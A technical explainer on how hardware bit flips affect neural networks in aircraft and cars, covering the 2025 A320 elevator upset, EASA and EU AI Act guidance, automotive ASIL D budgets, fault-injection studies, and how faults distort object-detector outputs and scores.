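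ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, which occupy 0.1 gigabytes in 32-bit floating point. At 6 errors per hour per gigabyte, unprotected weights would suffer about 0.6 bit flips an hour. One flip in 32 would hit the top exponent bit, where flips cause most of the damage, so this would happen about once every 50 flight hours. The limit for a catastrophic failure condition is once per billion hours, which is about 20 million times less often. This estimate is rough because memory types differ widely in sensitivity and many flips would be masked, but these corrections are unlikely to make up the difference. A network with a safety-critical role therefore needs both redundancy and protected memory, usually with error-correcting codes.

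### The A320 upset of October 2025

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue Flight 1230, an Airbus A320, was cruising at 35,000 feet between Cancún and Newark, in smooth air with the autopilot on, when its nose dropped without a command. The aircraft lost about 100 feet. Four flight attendants and 18 passengers suffered minor injuries, according to preliminary findings of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reproduced by the independent archive NTSB Reports (2025). The crew diverted to Tampa.

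The aircraft has two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which convert commands from the pilots or autopilot into movements of the control surfaces. In its report to the FAA, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* (2026), the airline mentioned a fault message for the second ELAC and named that computer as the cause, based on flight-recorder data. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French investigation bureau (BEA), says the pitch-down lasted four to five seconds and probably happened as control switched between ELACs.

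The ELACs run conventional flight-control software, not a neural network. The event is relevant here because Airbus concluded that a hardware upset had got past the protections of a certified flight-critical computer.

On 28 November, Airbus told airlines in its *Alert Operators Transmission* (2025) that the investigation had found a vulnerability to solar flares in "ELAC B" hardware running software version L104. EASA and the FAA issued emergency directives the same day. Airlines had to return each affected computer to the earlier version, L103+, before the aircraft's next flight, but could make up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where the work could be done. SIDC puts the recall at around 6,000 aircraft, of which fewer than 100 were still waiting by 1 December. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) counts 2,007 US-registered aircraft within the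 scope of the agency's directive, of which about 550 might need the change, at three hours' labour each.

The aircraft lost little altitude, but the FAA warned that an uncommanded elevator movement could overload the aircraft's structure and end in "loss of continued safe flight and landing", which is a catastrophic failure condition in the severity table.

### How strong is the evidence for radiation?

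Airbus reached its diagnosis by elimination. SIDC reports that Airbus engineers tested possible causes on a simulator connected to real aircraft components and ruled out every scenario except a radiation-induced upset. Elimination is a reasonable method for a fault that leaves no damage, but it can give the wrong answer if the list of scenarios omits the true cause.

The solar part of the explanation is weaker. Airbus publicly blamed "intense solar radiation", as reported in Castanet's *Airlines adopt software fix for Airbus A320*. SIDC found that no burst of solar protons was in progress on 30 October and considers a high-energy cosmic ray more plausible. Visual Approach (2025), an aviation analyst's newsletter, also checked the satellite measurements and found the days before the flight unusually quiet. These findings count against a solar flare, but a cosmic ray could still have flipped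 a bit, because cosmic rays reach aircraft all the time.

Visual Approach also notes that no aircraft is known to have pitched down during the much stronger storm of 11 to 13 November, when the affected software was still in service. This is weak evidence against radiation as the cause, because four hours at ten times the normal dose equal less than two days of ordinary flying, and the fleet had produced only one known event in all its time with the new software.

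The official documents are more cautious than Airbus's account. The NTSB's preliminary text refers to a concern with ELAC software design as a possible contributing factor, and neither it nor the directives mention radiation. Investigators examined the ELACs at their manufacturer Thales's plant in France and sent other components to their makers for testing, so the inquiry extends beyond the suspect computers. The NTSB released its preliminary report on 29 January 2026. The investigation was still open at the last public update, and no final report appears to have been published by early December 2026.

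EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) replaced the emergency directive in July. It still bars ELAC L104 but allows airlines to install later approved ELACs as well as L103+.

### Software as part of the protection

Unusually, the remedy for a suspected hardware fault in this case was older software on the same type of computer. Particles strike the circuits equally often under either version, so the difference must lie in what the computer does with a corrupted value. Ladkin, a specialist in system safety, writes in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?* (2025) that software can clearly make a computer more resilient to particle strikes. He could not readily see how new software would make one more susceptible, except by removing protective code that an earlier version contained.

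*Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) gives an example of such protective code from the landing-gear system of the Airbus A380. Daniels, a co-author of the aviation software standard DO-178C, worked on the system. Its main protection was redundancy, but EASA also required protection in the software. The team identified the critical data and stored three copies of each value, one of them with every bit inverted. When a particle corrupted one copy, the software detected the mismatch and restored the value from the other two. The inverted copy also helps against a fault that forces the same bit to 1 in all three copies, because it would then no longer be the inverse of the other two.

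This work is still necessary with error-correcting memory because, as Daniels notes, such memory does not protect values in the processor's registers and cache. The supporting guidance for DO-178C lists further defences, including watchdog timers that detect a stalled program, periodic checksums over critical memory, and repeated calculations to overcome a transient error.

Daniels suspects that version L104 introduced a function that the other channel did not cross-check and that lacked enough protection of this kind, but he calls this a guess. Whatever the exact mechanism was, if Airbus's diagnosis is right, the fault tolerance depended on a particular combination of hardware and software, and an update removed some of it.

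In an earlier accident, software failed to contain bad data that had another cause. On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, pitched down over the Indian Ocean, and more than 100 people were hurt. One of its three air-data units was producing spikes in the measured angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The other two units were healthy, but a flaw in the flight-control computers' algorithm let the faulty data through. Two spikes about 1.2 seconds apart led the computers to lower the nose as if the aircraft were about to stall. According to SIDC's account, the Australian investigators considered a particle strike extremely unlikely.

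For a neural network, "the software" includes the weights, the number format, the program that schedules the calculations and any checks on intermediate values. A supplier might retrain the network, convert it from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers or drop a range check to save time. Each change can alter how the network responds to a flipped bit without changing its accuracy on fault-free hardware. Fault-injection results for the old version may therefore not be valid for the new one.

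### What EASA asks of machine learning

In a paper for a September conference of aviation directors, EASA (2026) sorts AI applications by the role people play in their operation. Level 1 systems assist a human, Level 2 systems cooperate with a human and act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems may operate with little or no human intervention in real time. A network that points out other aircraft to a pilot is Level 1, and one that landed an uncrewed aircraft by itself would be Level 3.

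The most developed guidance is Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper, from March 2024, which covers Level 1 and 2 machine learning applications. EASA says the paper is not yet definitive or detailed guidance, but certification teams can refer to it in individual projects. Its central idea is learning assurance, in which developers show that they controlled the data and training well enough for the network to reach a stated performance, including on inputs not used in training. Developers need this approach because conventional assurance involves tracing each line of code back to a requirement, which is impossible for a trained weight.

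EASA and Daedalean call these steps a W-shaped process. Conventional development follows a V shape, in which engineers break requirements down on the left side and verify the finished parts against them on the right. Machine learning adds a second dip in the middle. For the traffic detector, the developers would first specify which aircraft it must find, at what distances and in what weather. They would then collect and label matching images, choose the type of network and how to measure its performance, train candidates, and evaluate the selected one on test images not used in training.

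The second half of the W begins with implementation, where the developers convert the trained model into a form that runs on the flight computer. They then verify the converted model there, including its speed, memory use and accuracy. An independent check confirms that they used the data correctly throughout, and the last step is to check the result against the original requirements.

Implementing a trained network on flight hardware can change it. The training computer may use 32-bit floating point while the flight chip uses 8-bit integers, and engineers may remove some of the weights to make the model faster. If a detector must find 99% of aircraft, and it finds 99.2% on the training computer but 98.7% after conversion, the flight version no longer meets the requirement. Cima and colleagues call it a fundamental requirement that performance guarantees still hold after this transition.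 Developers who derive a guarantee from the trained model have to understand how the conversion and the change of platform affect it.

This requirement concerns a chip that is working correctly, so meeting it does not show that the network tolerates hardware faults. But the conversion can affect fault tolerance, because the damage a bit flip can do depends largely on the number format. Engineers therefore need to inject faults into the converted model, on hardware like the aircraft's, since results from the 32-bit original may not apply.

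EASA's September 2026 paper describes AI assurance in terms of requirements, data, verification, robustness testing, monitoring and control of changes, and links it clearly to the aviation safety assessment. It does not treat hardware faults as a separate topic. The safety assessment covers them through the same probability limits, chip guidance and radiation memorandum that apply to other avionics. Learning assurance alone does not show how a bit flip could cause a network to miss an aircraft, so the applicant has to show this.

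### The state of the rules in late 2026

None of EASA's guidance on machine learning is binding yet. The agency published its first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. It contains general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics at Levels 1 and 2. Public comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not published its responses, according to AVweb. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual fields such as aircraft design and air traffic control. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* gave 2026 as the planned date.

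In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper. It adds Level 3 and further techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Comments were due by 12 August. Issue 03 is the last concept paper in the agency's current AI roadmap, so the remaining work is mainly to turn the guidance into rules.

A joint industry committee of SAE in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe is writing ARP6983/ED-324, a process standard for aeronautical products that contain machine learning. In 2024 EASA described the standard as in progress and expected to draw on it when completing its own means of compliance. EASA's September 2026 paper lists the agency's recent work on AI but does not mention the standard. In a 2024 roadmap, the FAA favoured introducing AI gradually, starting with lower-risk uses, and distinguished networks that stay fixed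 after training from those that keep learning in service. The roadmap is a plan for developing methods and does not give applicants a way to show compliance.

### How the EU AI Act reaches aircraft and cars

The AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs third-party approval under certain EU laws. For aircraft and cars, the Act applies its high-risk requirements only indirectly, by amending the sector laws. Article 108 amends the basic aviation regulation, and Articles 107 and 109 amend the two main regulations on vehicle approval and vehicle safety. When the European Commission writes new rules on AI safety components under these laws, it has to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account.

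Article 15 contains the requirement closest to hardware faults. It calls for high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and names technical redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans, as one way to do this. It sets no failure rate, so numerical limits will continue to come from the sectors' own rules and standards.

Aviation already uses this route, since EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to the Act's high-risk requirements. For cars, such provisions would naturally go in acts like the EU's regulation on fully automated vehicles, which the Commission adopted under one of the amended laws.

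### Has an airborne neural network been certified?

The most likely early candidate for certification is a traffic detection system. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* cites Guillaume Soudain, who manages EASA's AI programme, as saying that such an AI-based system could be certified early in 2026, with continuous safety assessment once in service. No certificate has been publicly confirmed. EASA's September 2026 paper still describes AI assistance for aircrew as something the industry is exploring, and it names no certified product. An applicant with a camera-based neural network therefore has no publicly documented approval to follow, and would have to agree with the authority, project by project, on how much evidence about hardware faults is enough.

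## Can an AI chip meet the strictest automotive failure limit?

Most published studies find that an unprotected AI chip exceeds its share of the strictest automotive limit, and that protecting its most sensitive parts can bring it within that share. Researchers usually assign the chip part of the 10 FIT that ISO 26262 allows for an ASIL D safety goal, then estimate how often soft errors would make the chip silently produce a wrong answer. Several assumptions behind these estimates can change the result tenfold or more.

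### Estimating the corruption rate

The estimate multiplies the rate at which stored bits flip by the amount of storage and by the share of flips that change the network's answer:

corruption rate = raw upset rate × amount of storage × share of upsets that change the answer.

Engineers calculate this for each part of the chip and add up the results. *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications* (Li, Hari and colleagues, 2017) applies the formula to Eyeriss, a research accelerator. The modelled version has a shared memory, called the global buffer, that holds 784 kilobytes, or 6.125 megabits. At a raw upset rate of 20.49 FIT per megabit, the buffer's bits would flip at a combined rate of about 125 FIT.

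When the chip ran ConvNet, a small five-layer image classifier, 69.7% of the injected flips changed the top label, which gives 87.5 FIT. When it ran AlexNet, a deeper classifier, only 0.16% did, which gives 0.2 FIT. The memory and the raw upset rate were the same in both cases, so a corruption rate is of little use without the name of the network it was measured on.

The number format also affects the corruption rate. Li and colleagues compared two 32-bit fixed-point formats on AlexNet. With 21 bits reserved for the whole-number part, faults in the arithmetic circuits caused a corruption rate of 0.42 FIT. With 5 bits, the rate fell to 0.002 FIT, because a flipped bit could no longer produce such large values.

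The raw upset rate is also an estimate. The team extrapolated it from published measurements on an older manufacturing process, after correcting a mistake they found in those measurements.

In their 2025 retrospective, Li and colleagues recall that researchers had believed neural networks were largely resilient to soft errors because the networks tolerate small disturbances. The 2017 results showed that one flipped bit could cause a dangerous error, and that a single unprotected memory could exceed 10 FIT. Error-correcting codes can protect large memories with fairly little overhead, so later studies have paid more attention to flip-flops, the circuits that each hold one bit inside the processing logic.

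### Injecting faults into circuits and into software

Circuit-level injection uses the chip's design files to simulate the state of the circuit in every clock cycle. Engineers flip one bit at a chosen moment and compare the output with that of a fault-free run. This shows exactly where a wrong value travels, and it works for control circuits as well as data. But manufacturers rarely release their design files, and the simulation is slow. In *ENFOR-SA* (Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues, 2026), simulating a single ResNet-50 layer on a complete chip with a small 8-by-8 array of multipliers took 76 minutes.

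Software-level fault injection runs the network in an ordinary machine-learning program and flips a bit in a weight or an activation. It is fast and needs no chip design files. However, the program does not model the chip's control circuits, how long a corrupted value stays in the hardware, or how many calculations use it.

*FIdelity* (He, Balaprakash and Li, 2020) builds some of this hardware behaviour into fast software tests. It works out which activations a fault in each type of flip-flop could reach in NVDLA, NVIDIA's open-source accelerator, then corrupts the matching set in software. One input register feeds 16 multipliers at once, so a bit flip there corrupts 16 activations, while a flip in a register that holds a running total corrupts only one.

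The researchers checked the method with 60,000 circuit-level fault injections, about 10,000 of which had a visible effect. Of these, 8,262 involved data flip-flops, and in every such case the software model produced exactly the same wrong values as the circuit-level injection.

They then ran 46 million injections in software. With the object detector YOLO, the unprotected accelerator had a failure rate of 9.5 FIT, counting crashes as well as wrong outputs. They set a limit of 0.2 FIT because they estimated that NVDLA's flip-flops would occupy about 2% of a Tesla driving chip. Flip-flops that control whole layers made up only 11% of the total but contributed most to the failure rate. Li and colleagues had left control circuits out of their 2017 experiments, reasoning that the main processor does most of the scheduling. Protecting the flip-flops that control whole layers would not be enough,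 since the three image classifiers tested with those flip-flops assumed to be protected still exceeded 0.2 FIT.

Simple software fault injection can underestimate or overestimate how often hardware faults cause errors. In a study by He and colleagues, flipping single bits in software underestimated NVDLA's failure rate by up to 25 times. Tonetto and colleagues found that software injection overestimated the effect of faults inside a multiplier array. Across ten networks, an average of 2.98% of faults changed the top label when injected in software, compared with 0.55% when injected at circuit level.

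The two studies' results probably differ because they counted different faults. The NVDLA total includes control faults, which plain software injection misses. In the multiplier array, a corrupted value may stay in a register for only one cycle and affect few results, whereas software injection corrupts the value for every calculation that uses it.

The gap between software and circuit-level results was widest for vision transformers, which relate all parts of an image to one another instead of sliding a small grid across it. For the transformer DeiT-T, the share of harmful faults was 9.95% in software and 0.91% at circuit level. For ResNet-50, it was 0.97% and 0.34%. The transformer therefore appeared about ten times as vulnerable as ResNet-50 in software, but less than three times as vulnerable at circuit level. These shares cover only faults inside the array. Calculating a FIT rate would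 also require the raw upset rate, the number of flip-flops and the faults in the rest of the chip.

Tonetto and colleagues were able to run nearly 42 million fault injections because their tool simulates only the block of multiplications containing the fault at circuit level and runs everything else in software. As a result, it is on average only 6% slower than software injection alone.

Circuit-level tests also show which registers most need protection. Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network*, injected faults into an accelerator that multiplies 8-bit numbers and adds up the products in 32-bit registers. When the accelerator ran LeNet, a small early classifier, to sort photographs into ten classes, up to 30% of bit flips in the 32-bit registers changed the label, while flips in the 8-bit registers almost never did.

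The same accumulators were much less sensitive when LeNet classified handwritten digits, with a maximum of about 2.5%. Jonckers and colleagues think this is because LeNet is much more accurate on digits (98.6% against 70.8%), so a small numerical error is less likely to change the classification. They were studying chips for high-radiation environments, and the networks were far smaller than those used in cars.

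Neither kind of injection measures how often bits flip in the first place. Engineers need field data or radiation-beam tests for that.

### How many faults are enough?

Testing every possible fault is impractical even in software. In *Aspis*, Schmedding, Yang and colleagues counted the fault sites in OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. The convolutional layers of its networks contain 5,811,616 weights of 32 bits each, or 185,971,712 bits that could flip. Testing each flip on 1,000 images at 10 milliseconds per image would take about 59 years. Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, has about 2.4 billion such sites. The number is even larger at circuit level, because every flip-flop is a separate fault site in every clock cycle.

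Engineers therefore inject a random sample of faults, much as a pollster interviews a sample of voters. For a large population, the required number of injections is approximately

*n* = *z*² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *e*²,

where *p* is the expected share of harmful faults, *e* is the margin of error and *z* depends on the confidence level. For 99% confidence, *z* is about 2.576. If nothing is known about *p*, engineers use 0.5, which gives the largest sample. A margin of one percentage point then requires about 16,600 injections, whether there are 186 million possible faults or 2.4 billion.

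A margin of error of one percentage point is too wide for many safety calculations. The Eyeriss buffer has a raw upset rate of 125 FIT, so an error of one point in the share of upsets that are harmful changes the result by 1.25 FIT, which could be the accelerator's entire allowance. If the true share is 0.1%, measuring it to within a tenth of its value at 99% confidence takes about 660,000 fault injections.

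Li and colleagues injected 3,000 faults into each type of Eyeriss buffer. For AlexNet, none of the faults in the small image registers caused corruption. At 95% confidence, this shows only that fewer than about 0.1% of faults in those registers would cause corruption.

Sample sizes grow quickly when engineers want a separate estimate for each layer and bit position. *TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of injections by grouping the values that faults corrupt. The value matters because flipping the same exponent bit makes 0.5 enormous but 3 tiny. Earlier methods sampled by layer and bit position but did not group values.

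For each layer and bit, TreeFI first records how often each value occurs in fault-free runs. A regression tree, a simple statistical model that splits data into ranges, then divides the values into intervals within which a flip has a similar numerical effect. Each interval *k* gets a risk score *r* between 0 and 1, based on the size of that effect. The number of injections in the interval is proportional to

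*W* × √(*r* × (1 − *r*)),

where *W* is the share of values that fall in it. Suppose 90% of values lie in an interval with a risk score of 0.01 and 10% in one with a score of 0.5. The smaller interval then receives about 36% of the injections, because its outcomes are much harder to predict.

After the injections, TreeFI weights each interval's measured failure rate by *W* and adds up the results. If 0.1% of faults in the large interval and 40% in the small one change the answer, the overall rate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 40%, or 4.09%. Without the weighting, the extra injections in the risky interval would make the network's failure rate look higher than it is.

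Bires and colleagues tested TreeFI on ResNet8, a network small enough for them to inject every activation fault. TreeFI needed 34,934 injections and 28 minutes, compared with 740,354 injections and just over seven hours for an earlier statistical method. Its estimates stayed within one percentage point of the exhaustive results. For the vision transformer DeiT-Small, it cut the number of injections 72-fold, from about 1.75 million to 24,254. The reduction for weight faults was smaller, about 11-fold on average, because weights vary less than activations.

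The risk score is a guess made before any injection, and a poor guess can make the estimate inaccurate. Of the 88 combinations of settings tried on ResNet8, 28 missed the one-point target, mostly because they concentrated the injections too heavily. The experiments also used only single-bit flips in 32-bit floating-point numbers. TreeFI reduces the computation that software injection needs, but like other software injection methods, it leaves out control circuits and hardware masking.

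### The Arm Ethos-U55 study

In *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator*, Tyagi, Jeyapaul and colleagues (2024) tested a commercial chip design against ASIL D. The Ethos-U55 is a small neural-network accelerator that works alongside a simple Arm processor. The chipmaker NXP has built it and a related model into processors for uses such as driver monitoring. The team had access to the design files and included researchers who had worked at Arm.

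The researchers tested four sizes of the accelerator, with 32, 64, 128 and 256 multiply-and-add units. Each size ran three networks: the image classifiers CifarNet and ResNet-18, and the speech recogniser Wav2Letter. For each application, the researchers injected more than 2 million faults at circuit level, choosing a flip-flop and a clock cycle for each fault and running the simulation to the end. For the image classifiers, they counted a silent corruption whenever the top label changed.

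All four sizes of the accelerator met the failure limit for ASIL B and C but missed the limit for ASIL D. The smallest was the least vulnerable. On every size, CifarNet had the lowest corruption rate and Wav2Letter had the highest.

The most sensitive block was the traversal unit, which controls the order of data flow through the calculation. The weight decoder, which reads the weights and sends them to the multipliers, came next. A block's size did not predict its sensitivity. The unit that applies activation functions is almost as large as the traversal unit, but far fewer of its faults changed the answer, because the activation function and the later layers often masked them.

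### From 10 FIT to a single inference

To compare these measurements with ASIL D, Tyagi and colleagues converted the limit into corruptions per inference (one run of the network). They assumed that the whole driving chip may have 10 FIT and that the accelerator's share of this limit equals its share of the chip's area. The smallest version takes up 12% of the area, so its limit is 1.2 FIT, or 1.2 × 10^−9 failures per hour. One inference takes 0.3 milliseconds, or about 8.3 × 10^−8 hours. Multiplying the two gives a limit of 10^−16 corruptions per inference.

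| Multiply-and-add units | Share of chip area | Share of 10 FIT | Calculated limit per inference | Limit in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 12% | 1.2 | 1.0 × 10^−16 | 1.0 × 10^−16 |
| 64 | 14% | 1.4 | 1.2 × 10^−16 | 1.2 × 10^−16 |
| 128 | 17% | 1.7 | 1.4 × 10^−16 | 1.5 × 10^−16 |
| 256 | 27% | 2.7 | 2.3 × 10^−16 | 2.3 × 10^−16 |

The paper gives the FIT limits as 0.12, 0.14, 0.17 and 0.27, but these are the area fractions before multiplication by 10. Only values ten times higher reproduce the paper's limits per inference. The error does not affect the comparison with ASIL D, which uses the limits per inference, but quoting 0.12 FIT as the accelerator's allowance would make the requirement ten times too strict.

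The conversion also assumes that the accelerator runs continuously. A camera network that processes 40 frames a second, at 0.3 milliseconds each, keeps it busy only 1.2% of the time. The network performs 144,000 inferences an hour, so if flips between frames do no harm, 1.2 FIT would allow about 8.3 × 10^−15 corruptions per inference, 83 times the paper's limit. An accelerator that exceeds the paper's limit by less than a factor of 83 could therefore still meet ASIL D in such a car.

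Other corrections make the limit stricter. If the sensors, brakes and other parts use 8 of the 10 FIT, the driving chip is left with 2. A 12% share is then 0.24 FIT, and the limit per inference falls to a fifth. The 12% area share also looks high for such a small accelerator, since He and colleagues assigned NVDLA's flip-flops only 2% of the same Tesla chip.

The measurements in this comparison are also incomplete. Tyagi and colleagues used raw upset rates only for alpha particles, not neutrons. They assumed that error-correcting codes or parity checks protect the memories, and they did not count crashes. The study covers only soft errors, but permanent faults also count toward the 10 FIT limit.

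The size of the shortfall is also hard to verify. At the study's raw rate of 50 FIT per megabyte of flip-flops, about 200,000 flip-flops would have a combined upset rate of 1.2 FIT, the accelerator's limit. If one upset in 20 changed the answer, the accelerator would need about 4 million flip-flops to exceed that limit, which is a lot for a small embedded design. The paper does not report the accelerator's flip-flop count. Its introduction also reports measured corruption rates below 10^−16 per inference, while its results section reports rates at or above that value.

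Raw upset rates vary so much between manufacturing processes that they can determine whether a chip passes. The study's rate for flip-flops is 50 FIT per megabyte at 16 nanometres and 10 at 7 nanometres, while He and colleagues used 600, based on measurements of an older 40-nanometre process. If nothing else changed, the 9.5 FIT they found for YOLO would fall to about 0.8 FIT at the 16-nanometre rate and 0.16 FIT at the 7-nanometre rate. The 7-nanometre result is just within their limit of 0.2 FIT, before adding upsets caused by neutrons.

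### Protecting only the sensitive blocks

The simplest protection is to build two copies of the accelerator and compare their outputs, which at least doubles its area. Tyagi and colleagues looked for a design with less overhead. They considered duplicating individual blocks and replacing flip-flops with larger, "hardened" versions that a particle is less likely to flip. One type of hardened flip-flop also filters out brief voltage pulses from neighbouring logic.

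Simulating every combination would have taken too long, so the researchers used a statistical model that they had checked against circuit-level injection. The model adds up each block's contribution. It treats a duplicated block's contribution as zero, on the assumption that the comparison catches every error. Hardening makes a flip less likely but leaves some risk.

Hardening every block added about 60% to the area and narrowly missed the ASIL D limit. Combining hardening with duplication worked better. The lowest-overhead designs that met the limit all duplicated the traversal unit and the weight decoder, and used hardened flip-flops in most of the other blocks. The largest version of the accelerator needed duplicates of five of its six blocks, so selective protection saved less there.

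The abstract gives the extra area as 38%, but the results section gives 53% as the lowest figure for a design that meets the limit. Both are well below the extra area needed for full duplication. The first steps bring the most benefit. About 15% extra area reduced the corruption rate to 3 × 10^−16 per inference, and meeting the limit took roughly another 30%.

Duplication only detects a fault, so the car still needs a fallback. The best blocks to duplicate also depend on the network. The unit that moves data in and out of memory was more sensitive than the activation unit when the accelerator ran ResNet-18, but not necessarily when it ran CifarNet. Protection designed around a few networks may therefore be too weak for another.

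## How does a single bit flip change what a vehicle detects?

Most bit flips leave an object detector's output unchanged, but a few can make it report many objects that don't exist or miss real ones. The usual accuracy score for detectors is a poor measure of this damage because it can fall by more than half when faults spoil one image in thirty, yet barely change when they make real cars disappear. The vehicle's response depends largely on how long the error lasts and how much room there is in the surrounding traffic.

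### Average precision

To score a detector, engineers compare its boxes with boxes people drew around the real objects. They measure the overlap with intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A predicted box is a true positive if it has the right class and a high enough IoU with a real object's box, often 0.5 or more. A predicted box that matches nothing is a false positive, and a real object with no matching box is a false negative.

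Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Average precision (AP) combines them. For each class, the scoring software ranks the predicted boxes from all test images in one list by the detector's confidence. It then works down the list, recalculates precision and recall after each box, and plots precision against recall. The area under the curve is the AP for that class, and the overall score is the mean across classes. With an IoU threshold of 0.5, the score is called AP50.

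Suppose ten images each contain one car, and a detector finds eight of the cars with no false positives. Precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.8, so the AP is 80%. A fault then adds eight ghost cars to one image, all ranked above the real cars because they have higher confidence. After the *k*th real car, precision is now *k*/(*k* + 8), which rises to 0.5 at the eighth. Scoring software usually assigns each recall the highest precision reached at that recall or beyond, which here is 0.5 at every recall up to 0.8. The ghost cars in that one image therefore halve the AP to 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%.

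Suppose faults add ten ghosts to every image, all with lower confidence than the real cars. The ghosts rank below the last real car, so the AP stays at 80%. But downstream software that accepts boxes at the ghosts' confidence would treat them as obstacles in every frame.

Qutub, Geissler and colleagues identified both problems in *Hardware faults that matter* (2022). They also objected that AP weights rare and common classes equally, so a few ghost detections in a rare class can pull down the whole score.

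### Counting corrupted images

Qutub and colleagues proposed counting images instead of objects. Their measure, IVMOD (image-wise vulnerability metric for object detection), compares a faulty run with a fault-free run on the same image. For *N* runs, the rate of silent data corruption is

IVMOD_SDC = (1/*N*) × Σ [(FP_faulty ≠ FP_clean or FN_faulty ≠ FN_clean) and no infinity or NaN].

FP and FN are the numbers of false positives and false negatives in one image. The bracket equals 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise. The measure is the share of runs in which a fault silently changes the number of ghost objects or missed objects. A companion measure, IVMOD_DUE, is the share of runs that produce an infinity or a NaN.

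The software also matches boxes to objects differently from AP. It looks for the best overall assignment in each image, regardless of confidence, and engineers can relax the requirement that a box and its object have the same class.

IVMOD_SDC doesn't measure severity, since one extra box counts the same as 300, so Qutub and colleagues reported the severity of each corruption separately. The metric also counts a fault that removes an existing false positive. Because it compares only totals, it misses a fault that removes one false positive and creates another in the same image.

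### Two scores that mislead in opposite directions

The 2022 experiments tested three detectors (YOLOv3, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN) on CoCo, a dataset of everyday photographs, and on Kitti and Lyft, two datasets of driving scenes. They covered six pairings of detector and dataset, with 1,000 images from each dataset. The researchers injected 50,000 random single-bit flips into activations and, separately, into weights, with one flip per run. All values were 32-bit floating-point numbers, and all faults were in convolutional layers.

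Activation faults silently corrupted 0.4% to 1.8% of images, depending on the pairing, and weight faults corrupted 1.5% to 4.2%. These rates apply once a flip has occurred.

For YOLOv3 on Kitti, weight faults reduced AP50 from 89.4% to 34.4%, although they corrupted the detections in only 3.2% of images. The score fell so far because corrupted images gained an average of 59 ghosts (detections of objects that aren't there), and the average confidence of all boxes in these images rose from 0.52 to almost 1. Averaged over the whole test set, the faults added nearly two ghosts per image, most of them ranked ahead of the real objects.

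Almost all the harmful weight faults were flips of the top exponent bit, which a random flip hits 1 time in 32 (3.1%). This is close to the 3.2% figure, which suggests that nearly every flip of that bit corrupts the image and that other flips are almost always harmless.

For Faster R-CNN on Kitti, AP50 instead understated the effect of activation faults. It changed by less than 0.1%, although Qutub and colleagues found that 0.7% of images lost more than 30% of their correct detections. (Their severity results give 33.3% as the average loss per corrupted image, so some of these images probably lost less.) The faults created no ghosts and barely changed the confidence of the remaining boxes. A few missing objects in a few images make little difference to a score pooled over the whole dataset.

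The table shows the average damage to an image once a fault has silently corrupted it.

| Detector and dataset | Ghosts added, activation fault | Ghosts added, weight fault | Correct detections lost, activation fault | Correct detections lost, weight fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, CoCo | 333 | 198 | 42.2% | 23.3% |
| YOLOv3, Kitti | 36 | 59 | 41.3% | 21.7% |
| YOLOv3, Lyft | 174 | 145 | 46.6% | 21.3% |
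| RetinaNet, CoCo | 33 | 7 | 16.1% | 4.0% |
| Faster R-CNN, CoCo | 0 | 0 | 25.3% | 9.6% |
| Faster R-CNN, Kitti | 0 | 0 | 33.3% | 29.6% |

The number of ghosts is a poor guide to how much of the road they block. YOLOv3 produced far fewer ghosts on Kitti than on CoCo, but they were much larger. After a weight fault, ghosts covered 40% of the image on CoCo and 81% on Kitti, which would leave almost no room to drive if a planner treated them all as obstacles.

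Radiation tests show that the type of hardware fault also matters. When Rech and his collaborators ran YOLO on a graphics processor in a neutron beam, turning on the memory's error correction cut silent corruptions roughly tenfold. Without error correction, most corruptions were tolerable because the detections stayed good enough. Most of those that remained after it was turned on altered the detections, because they came from faults in the processor's logic, so dangerous corruptions fell by a smaller factor.

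### Newer detectors

The 2022 study tested older detectors such as YOLOv3, which dates from 2018. In *Global Clipper*, Syed, Paulitsch and colleagues (2024) from the same Intel laboratory ran about 3.3 million inferences on two transformer-based detectors and two older networks. A single bit flip inside the transformer DINO-DETR was enough to produce ghost objects. On Kitti, weight faults lowered its AP50 from 86.9% to 81.6%, a much smaller drop than YOLOv3's.

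Without protection, up to about 6% of the transformers' runs gave faulty detections. This is higher than the 2022 rates but not directly comparable with them, because Syed and colleagues counted only flips in the sign and exponent, which make up 9 of the 32 bits. Their figure also includes infinities and NaNs. If flips in the other 23 bits are harmless, 6% corresponds to about 1.7% of all flips, which is within the 2022 range. Changing the architecture has therefore not removed the problem, and these results don't show that it made the problem much worse.

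Deliberately chosen flips do far more damage than random ones. In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025), one or two selected flips cut the detection performance of YOLOv8-seg, a newer YOLO model, by over 77%. In one image, the corrupted network missed a dog and reported a bird on the dog's tail. This is a worst case, because an attacker or a search program can choose which bits to flip, whereas neutrons flip bits at random. The result still shows that a detector can contain a few extremely sensitive bits that a random sample would almost certainly miss.

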